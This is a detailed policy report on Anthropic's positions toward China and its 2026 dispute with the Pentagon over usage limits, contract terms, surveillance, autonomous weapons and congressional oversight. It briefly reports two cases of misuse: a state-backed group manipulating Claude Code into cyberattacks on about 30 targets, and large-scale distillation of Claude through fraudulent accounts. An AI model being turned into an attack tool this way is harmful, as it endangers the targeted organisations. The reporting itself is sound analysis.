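Anthropic has acted on the argument mainly by refusing customers, lobbying for chip controls and accusing Chinese laboratories of copying its models. Refusing customers cost it money. In September 2025, it stopped serving any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by entities based in China or other countries it treats as adversarial. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, the bar applies wherever the subsidiary is and also covers customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology group, for example, would lose access. OpenAI had blocked access from within China since 2024, but Chhabra told the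 Senate that no other frontier developer restricted customers by ownership as Anthropic did.

When Anthropic began refusing Chinese-owned customers, one of its executives told the Financial Times to expect a loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2026, Amodei put the revenue forgone at "several hundred million dollars". Neither gave a period or named the customers, so outsiders cannot check the estimates. If Amodei's figure is right, Anthropic gave up more revenue than its Pentagon agreement, capped at $200 million, could have paid.

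A loss of $300 million a year would have been about 13% of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of early 2025. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026 it would be less than 0.5%, although these customers would probably have spent more by then. The policy also had some commercial value. Some of the barred companies develop competing models, and a developer may reasonably prefer not to help them. Chhabra cited the bar in his testimony as evidence that Anthropic puts national security first. That reputation is useful for a government supplier, though it did not stop the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few months later. On balance, the policy is the best evidence that Anthropic means what it writes about China, because the company lost the revenue immediately and could not be sure of the benefits.

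Lobbying for chip controls harms Anthropic less. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) summarises an interview in which Amodei compared selling advanced Nvidia chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The month before, President Trump had decided to let Nvidia sell one of its better chips there, so Amodei was criticising the government's policy as well as his supplier's business. His June essay supports two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls. In 2025 Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling, but that November it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company, so the quarrel evidently did not ruin the relationship.

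Developers have a commercial reason to present their work as competition with China. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, whose models are often cheaper, and stop Chinese buyers from bidding for the chips that developers need in vast numbers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the point about competitors in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article from the state newspaper Global Times. The article also quotes Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who argues that a company gains policy importance and a higher valuation once people see it as "strategic infrastructure".

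These critics have their own interests, and the timing does not fit their account perfectly. Amodei was already calling for chip restrictions in 2024, before Chinese models were a serious commercial threat. As late as January 2026, according to TBPN Digest, he said that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor. Chinese competition has since become much stronger, so the restrictions now protect more of Anthropic's business than they did when he first proposed them.

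### Copying by questions

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over competitors who distil a commercial model without permission, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to Congress that month.

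The numbers come from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders cannot easily check who was behind the accounts. They also measure how much the accounts asked, not how much the resulting models improved. DeepSeek's share is about 150,000 answers, only about 1% of the total. If well chosen, those answers could help with a particular skill, but they are unlikely to account for most of what a frontier model can do. The case against MiniMax is much stronger on volume alone.

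It is also unclear whether distillation breaks the law or only the developer's terms of service. Anthropic asks Congress for a "legislative clarification that distillation attacks are illegal", which suggests that existing law leaves some doubt. According to *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, many people in China considered the accusations hypocritical. Musk made a similar complaint in the United States. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

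The argument intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), a Gizmodo article, reports that the model ranked above most American ones and that the Trump administration threatened sanctions over copying. Supporters of open models blamed Anthropic for pushing the government towards closed ones. Amodei answered that he objected to selling chips to China, but not to open models as such.

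Anthropic's opposition to Chinese developers distilling Claude serves its business more directly than its other positions on China. A developer that trains a model on Claude's outputs avoids much of the research cost, so it can charge less than Anthropic. But this commercial motive does not make the security concern false. A copied model may have Claude's skills without its safeguards, and once someone publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them.

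### China in the prospectus

Anthropic's S-1 filing of October 2026 describes what this could cost investors. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists the filing's China-related warnings. Some come from Anthropic's own choices, but most would apply to any large American developer.

| Subject | What the filing warns of, according to Zhou | Does it depend on Anthropic's stance? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost markets | Washington could stop Anthropic serving China-linked users, and Beijing could restrict American models | Partly, since Anthropic already refuses many of these customers |
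| Data rules | A Justice Department rule restricts passing certain data to partners, suppliers, staff and investors with Chinese links | No |
| Chip supply | Export controls affect who gets chips and at what price, and a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt supply for years | Mostly no, though Anthropic lobbies for tighter controls |
| Controls on models | Some foreign nationals may need authorisation to use the technology, even inside the United States | No |
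| Hacking | A state-backed Chinese group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets | Probably not |
| Copying | Competitors could extract Claude's abilities and sell them more cheaply | No |

The data rule, which took effect in April 2025, may require Anthropic to review or renegotiate contracts and to make service providers promise not to pass data to entities tied to "countries of concern". Anthropic also warns in its filing that export restrictions on models, like those of June 2026, could return or last longer. It discloses that its compliance measures have sometimes failed and that it has voluntarily reported breaches to the government.

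The hacking claim matches an account Anthropic published in November 2025. The company concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code into attacking technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic calls it the first recorded large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human involvement. Zhou notes that both the attribution and that description are the company's own. Anthropic has better evidence than anyone else about what happened on its systems, but it also had reasons to publicise a case that supported its warnings about China.

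In the filing, the company warns investors that stricter regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and expand faster. Amodei wants such regulation, but the warning doesn't really contradict his proposals, because a company has to disclose the risks of policies it supports. The warning does show why investors might value chip controls, which could offset some of those competitors' advantage.

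Chinese retaliation is the risk that Anthropic's stance could most plausibly increase. The filing mentions Chinese countermeasures, and China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Anthropic has little business left to lose in China, but its customers and suppliers have more.

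### Does the stance feed the race it describes?

Critics argue that describing AI as a contest with China makes the contest worse. One piece of evidence is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu expected AI to match his programming skill within a year, but thought refusing to help would change nothing because other companies would carry on. He felt he had to join "the cruel arms race". He wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that everyone should have cheap, open access to it.

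Liu's post only partly supports the criticism. The pressure he describes comes from competing companies in general and would probably remain even if Amodei stopped mentioning China. But Liu also distrusts Anthropic in particular, and that distrust strengthens his commitment to open models, which Anthropic considers risky at the frontier.

ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as unquestioned doctrine. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, is more sympathetic. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants.

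Anthropic's partial answer is that the American controls did not start China's push for chip independence, because its large programmes began years earlier. But if China believed that a rival was about to gain a lasting military advantage, it would have strong reasons to steal models, sabotage data centres or threaten force before that happened. The period of catching up would be more dangerous if the advantage were as large as the comparison with swordsmen and Marines implies.

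The United States and China may also be pursuing different goals. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a practical tool and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). If so, Anthropic may be warning about a goal that the Chinese government has not adopted. But DeepSeek does describe general intelligence as its goal, and the government could change its aims once a Chinese company got close.

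### Comparing AI to weapons

In his June essay, Amodei calls AI something countries must organise their strategy around, "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a paper from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, argues that such comparisons helped the Pentagon make its case against Anthropic. If a technology is as powerful as a nuclear weapon, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a company does. The developers had hoped to be the technology's responsible stewards, but officials who agreed that it was dangerous rejected them in that role.

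The objection is strong against a developer that wants sole authority over its models, but weaker against Amodei's proposal. He wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, limited to four specified risks and protected against political favouritism, and he writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control. A state can also control a dangerous technology without gaining the right to make the supplier build whatever the state wants, just as a law against selling uranium to terrorists does not oblige a mining company to make bombs.

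Even so, a company can't choose which conclusions officials draw from its warnings. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models shortly after the June essay appeared. The essay almost certainly did not cause the order, but Anthropic would have had difficulty arguing that the models had no strategic importance.

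### Have chip controls worked?

China's progress since 2022 is the most obvious evidence against the export controls. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy counts five major Chinese models released in about a month in early 2026. One of them, Zhipu's GLM-5, was trained entirely on Huawei chips. Chinese open-weight models had also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* concludes that the controls have not given the United States the advantage Amodei expects from them.

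In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra replies that the right comparison is with a China that had the same talent and energy and could also buy the chips, and he argues that the race would then be much tighter. Nobody can observe that alternative, but some indirect evidence supports his view. Anthropic's paper cites Chinese executives who name the shortage of computing power as a main constraint. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which they would be unlikely to do if Chinese chips were good enough.

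American law long allowed Chinese companies to use advanced chips remotely, because it controlled the sale of chips but not access to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost remote access entirely.

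The controls therefore seem to slow Chinese developers without stopping them. That is useful to someone who wants extra time, but it falls well short of the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's scenario. In May 2026, after more than three years of controls, the company put the American lead at "at least several months". Reaching the longer lead would require much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. It would also be a lead only in the models themselves, and Anthropic accepts in its paper that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more widely.

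### Talking to Beijing while trying to stay ahead

Anthropic published its policy paper on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing to meet Xi Jinping. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI* (2026) notes that the company was also in the middle of its legal battle with the government. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a response in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the timing inexplicable and criticized Anthropic for recommending tougher measures when it could have encouraged dialogue.

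The paper does support talks on safety, but it argues that they will go best when the United States has a large lead. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed slowing AI development. Developers would first admit outside evaluators. Democracies would then coordinate on limits and finally try to reach verifiable agreements with authoritarian governments. The essay also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei expected such measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

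Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by People's Daily Online, called this contradictory because Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. But rivals do negotiate while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. The harder problem is that an agreement to slow down would help preserve whatever lead existed at signing. China would have little reason to accept one while a year or two behind, unless it feared the technology itself or got something valuable in return.

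Tone may also affect cooperation. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The adviser acknowledges that the research did not cover political leaders. Leavy (2026) criticizes the essay from the opposite side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objecting to any slowdown.

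Trump and Xi met again in late September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The United States then announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Before the meeting, Shultz (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Altman was reportedly going to the state dinner, and mocked Amodei for telling CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". The contrast suggests that taking a hard line on China does not guarantee a developer a place near the negotiations, although a dinner invitation is weak evidence of influence.

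The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump described an agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". The remote-access rule took effect the same month. Washington was therefore restricting China's computing power while discussing safety with it, roughly as Amodei had recommended, and China did not withdraw from the talks. But neither government has published a binding limit on AI, so it is too early to tell whether pressure helps or hinders an agreement.

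According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. If the two countries put it in writing, the United States would be agreeing with China to something close to the limit on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic.

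## Who decides what a model may be used for once the military has it?

US law and the Pentagon's own policies already limit how the armed forces may use an AI model. A developer can add its own limits, but since January 2026 the Pentagon has been demanding contracts that override them for any lawful use. The dispute is mainly about who has the authority to set limits, but it also has a practical side, because a developer's rules mean little if it would never find out that someone broke them.

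### Where a developer can put its limits

A developer can train limits into the model, build them into filters and monitoring software around it, or write them into the contract. Anthropic has used all three, which the D.C. Circuit described as "three distinct kinds of restrictions" in its September 2026 opinion upholding the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. Anthropic has used training to prevent Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model to follow a "constitution", a set of general principles. According to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, these include balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

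Trained limits are part of the model, so they still work on a network that the developer cannot reach, but they can be hard to predict. A refusal to explain how to make nerve gas is easy to foresee, but a general respect for privacy is much vaguer. If an analyst asks Claude to find the connections in a list of phone numbers, the model often cannot tell whether the numbers belong to a foreign spy ring or to the organisers of a protest.

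Filters usually include a classifier, a smaller program that scores prompts or answers and can block them. A developer can change a classifier without retraining the main model, but the developer needs access to the system where the model runs. Anthropic gave up most of that access with Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national-security users.

A contract can be more exact than a filter because it can forbid a purpose. Officials can understand and follow a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, but a filter that checks one query at a time may not detect that surveillance. Such a ban is hard to enforce on a classified network, because the people best placed to notice a breach are the ones using the model, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling the developer.

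A strike on a school in Iran shows how little a supplier may know. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

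Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). He added that a human makes the final decision.

His answer does not establish whether Claude played a part in the strike. If a person did approve the strike, it probably did not break Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, even if Claude had suggested the target. So the military might have followed the contract exactly as Anthropic wrote it without that making any difference at Minab. And if Claude did treat old information as current, Anthropic could not look for the cause until the military reported the error.

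### The demand for any lawful use

The Pentagon's demand comes from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. In it, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*). He gave officials 180 days, which ran out on 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general.

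Anthropic was willing to give up most of its restrictions but wanted to keep two. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave quite different reasons for them:

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work. His objection was that AI could assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of any American's life, at a scale that existing law did not anticipate.
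- **Fully autonomous weapons.** By this he meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both choosing and attacking targets. He thought that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to power them. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and he wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The objection to autonomous weapons could therefore expire as models improve, while the objection to surveillance would get stronger.

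These may not always have been Anthropic's only two limits. Five days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that the company also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" military applications of Claude. Anthropic may have narrowed its position during the talks, or the report may have described an older or more general policy. The difference matters because a ban on all lethal applications would rule out much of what Maven does.

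Anthropic also objected to the Pentagon's attempts at compromise, saying that the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Yet OpenAI, which was negotiating at the same time, came away with the impression that the department considered one of the forbidden uses, mass domestic surveillance, illegal and did not intend to do it. On surveillance, Anthropic and the Pentagon were mostly arguing about whether a supplier could rule it out by contract.

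### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within days. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives some of the clauses from the 28 February text, along with language added on 2 March. The table compares these clauses with what Anthropic wanted.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broad military and intelligence use, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, consistent with operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | No change |
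| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with listed authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
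| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate exception | The model will not take over decisions for which the same authorities require human approval | No change |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Foreign intelligence allowed | Intelligence work must comply with listed laws and orders | The department affirmed that they will not use the service without a new agreement |

The weapons clause is much weaker than Anthropic's. It applies only where some other rule requires human control, so it adds no requirement of its own. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy and no law required human control, the clause would not prohibit anything.

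OpenAI disputes this, saying that the agreement refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits on its models. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. An unpublished clause may settle the point, but a government lawyer could reasonably read the published wording as meaning whatever policy is in force at the time.

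The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness. Much of what data brokers sell is arguably not "private information" in the legal sense, and monitoring can be extensive without being "unconstrained". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, which apparently predates the revision, found nothing in OpenAI's terms to prevent the kind of data analysis that worried Amodei. The March language addresses this by naming commercially acquired data. It also covers domestic surveillance of any size, which makes it broader than Anthropic's exception in that respect. The remaining gap concerns intent, because if the military picks up an American's messages while targeting a foreigner, it can say that the surveillance of the American was not deliberate.

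OpenAI relies at least as much on technical control. The agreement covers only models running in the cloud, so OpenAI does not supply copies for "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. The company keeps full discretion over its safety software, including classifiers it can run and update, and its own security-cleared engineers and researchers are involved. It can also end the agreement if the government breaks the terms.

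OpenAI argues that this is safer than relying on a usage policy, as it says other developers have done. The argument has some force, given how little Anthropic could see on Claude Gov. But cloud-only deployment is a weaker barrier than OpenAI suggests. It makes it hard to put the model inside a weapon that must work without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send the coordinates to a weapon over a network. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that, for this reason, the official definition of an autonomous weapon needs updating to cover the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

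Outsiders cannot check how well any of this works, because OpenAI has published only selected clauses of the agreement and its cleared staff cannot freely describe what they see. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that the agreement stays within OpenAI's stated limits.

Google and xAI have published less. The War Department's May announcement applies the phrase "lawful operational use" to both. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* discusses the plan, which Hegseth announced at SpaceX, to run xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks, but the plan does not show what restrictions, if any, apply. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer, but neither Google nor xAI has shown that it accepted them. Google's AI principles still promise human oversight, but they do not bind the Pentagon.

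### What "lawful" leaves open

A contract term that allows any lawful use prohibits only what the law already prohibits. For surveillance, the main gap in the law is data the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Phone apps collect similar records, and brokers sell them. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data it bought commercially. In 2024, the House passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it.

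Amodei made the same point about records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. The government could buy such data long before it had language models, but it never had enough analysts to study everyone. A model could summarise millions of people's records cheaply, so people might lose the protection the law gave them in practice even if the law itself didn't change.

The legal authorities cited in OpenAI's original clause do impose limits. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order to wiretap someone inside the United States. The clause also cites Executive Order 12333, which sets rules for intelligence agencies but lets them collect publicly available information about Americans under approved procedures. A president can amend an executive order without Congress.

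By accepting the March language, the Pentagon seems to have agreed not to do something the law would probably allow. That is hard to reconcile with a strict rule against limits set by suppliers. Officials could reply that they only wrote down what they already intended, but Anthropic could have made the same argument for its own exception.

There is even less law on autonomous weapons. General rules on the use of force apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but Astral Codex Ten found no statute specifically on autonomous weapons. The main rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department replaced it in January 2023.

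The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and must undergo rigorous testing in realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

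The Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons is wider than Anthropic's. It includes a weapon that picks its own targets while a person watches and can override it, whereas Amodei objected to taking people out of the loop entirely. The two sides could therefore agree to a sentence about "autonomous weapons" and mean different things by it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions had already entered the February dispute.

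"Appropriate" is also a flexible word. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 text replaced "shall" with "will" in the sentence on human judgment. A Pentagon official said the change followed the department's style guide and was not deliberate. The flexibility has a reasonable purpose, since a ship's defence against incoming missiles may have to fire faster than a person can choose each target. But OpenAI's clause depends on Pentagon policy requiring human "control", while the directive it refers back to calls for human "judgment" and permits weapons that act without further human input.

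The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed on 5 June, gave the secretary of war 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which again does not cover lawful purchases of data. EPIC, a privacy group, accused the memorandum of paying lip service to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

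Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the speed. He asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger failures in hastily fielded systems. The United States could also lose its bases or its right to fly in an ally's territory after an accident there. Outsiders have trouble judging how well the existing reviews work because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

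### An elected government or the developer

The Pentagon's side has a strong democratic argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question generals and cut their budgets, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI voted for their usage policies. How much surveillance a country should allow is a political question, and people who agree with Amodei's answer might feel differently about a chief executive who used the same power to forbid military aid to an ally. NSPM-11 appeals to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" running from the democratic process to the soldiers who carry out a mission, and a supplier with its own rules is outside that chain.

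Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. The D.C. Circuit describes a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, which left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Amodei has written that Anthropic never raised objections to particular operations. Both accounts could be true if the disagreement was over what the terms meant, but even that kind of disagreement is a problem during a military operation. Using several suppliers could make this worse, because one company's terms might forbid a plan that another's allow.

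The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify a system troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets this as aimed at developers that want to limit how the government uses their products.

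A rule about capability does not fit the companies' positions well. Anthropic insisted on contractual limits but had few technical means of enforcing them on classified networks, apart from whatever it had trained into Claude. OpenAI accepted lawful use, but its published terms let it run and update classifiers that could block a request. By that measure, OpenAI had more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic did. Its arrangement may still comply if the government has approved the classifiers, but that approval would limit OpenAI's "full discretion" over them.

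The argument for the developer begins with sellers' ordinary freedom to decline to supply a product for a purpose they object to. Federal purchasing rules also start from the vendor's own licence. Amodei accepted that the department could choose contractors who better matched its vision, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. This falls well short of a veto over military operations, because the Pentagon could still conduct any operation with another company's model, and within months it had mostly replaced Claude. A private veto would be a much more serious concern if only one company could supply a capable model.

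Someone also has to decide what counts as "lawful", and for classified work that is usually a lawyer in the same government that wants to use the model. Courts rarely review such decisions, and the public may learn of them years later, as it did when Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2013. Government lawyers had approved that programme and a secret court had authorised it, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never allowed it. A contractual limit at least gives the developer a reason to object.

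Anthropic also knows things about Claude that a buyer does not, because it has tested the model in ways the buyer has not. It is normal for a manufacturer to refuse to certify a product for conditions in which it expects the product to fail. An aircraft maker does not interfere in military strategy by publishing a maximum load, and Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons is the same kind of claim.

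But the air force can decide to exceed an aircraft's maximum load in an emergency and accept the risk, and the Pentagon knows more than Anthropic does about the mission, the enemy and the alternatives. A model that makes mistakes might still be better than an exhausted crew facing fifty incoming drones. The developer's expertise is a strong reason to let it disclose what its tests found and insist on more testing, but a weaker reason to give it the final decision on how the model is used.

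Anthropic's expertise gives it no special authority on surveillance, because Claude would probably be quite good at it and the objection is that it should not happen. Like any seller, Anthropic is entitled to refuse the work on those grounds. But one company's refusal protects Americans only until the government finds another supplier, so anyone who shares Amodei's concern has reason to want a law.

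### Limits set by Congress

A statute would meet the democratic objection, because elected representatives would set limits that apply to every supplier. It would also change what "any lawful use" means without anyone renegotiating a contract.

The most advanced proposal is in the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. Most of its language on autonomy came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The committee's version also borrowed from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, whose provision on "ultimate human responsibility" is meant to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate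 human responsibility’*).

The committee's text would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make the phrase more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets, which could help investigators after a strike like the one at Minab. The department would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses and, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, share details of its safety testing with Congress.

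One absolute prohibition would bar the military from using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

The text is otherwise fairly permissive. It endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would not enact Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, although its requirements for supervision and manual control would rule out some of the same systems. Liang found it less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Congress was thus closest to agreement on weapons, where the Pentagon already had a policy, and further from agreement on purchased data, where existing law is weakest.

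The testing requirements also need staff to carry them out. The committee would give much of this work to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. If the cut went through, the military would have to rely more on the developers' own evaluations, even though it objects to letting them decide what a model is fit for.

The House Armed Services Committee was less strict, telling the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updated the directive. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put firm limits in the final bill. On 8 December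 both chambers released new versions, which still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*. None of the Senate committee's limits was law at that point, and the final bill need not include them.

A separate bipartisan bill would address how little anyone outside the Pentagon knows. In October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance. The reports would not forbid any use of a model, but they could help officials decide which uses need a rule.

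Congress may find it harder to get information directly from the developers. On 20 November President Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately of any congressional request about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, the order also covers subcontractors and requires contractors to follow instructions to withhold communications that the government considers privileged. A developer that learned of a troubling use of its model could therefore need the administration's permission to show Congress what it had told the Pentagon.

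## What can a government do to a developer that refuses its terms?

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Anthropic has never disputed that the Pentagon may do this. In 2026 the US government went much further by labelling Anthropic a security risk, telling every federal agency to stop using Claude, and telling defence contractors to cut their ties with the company. Anthropic sued, and two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about much of what the government did. Officials also used or threatened to use other powers, some of which can be applied to a developer that has never sold to the military.

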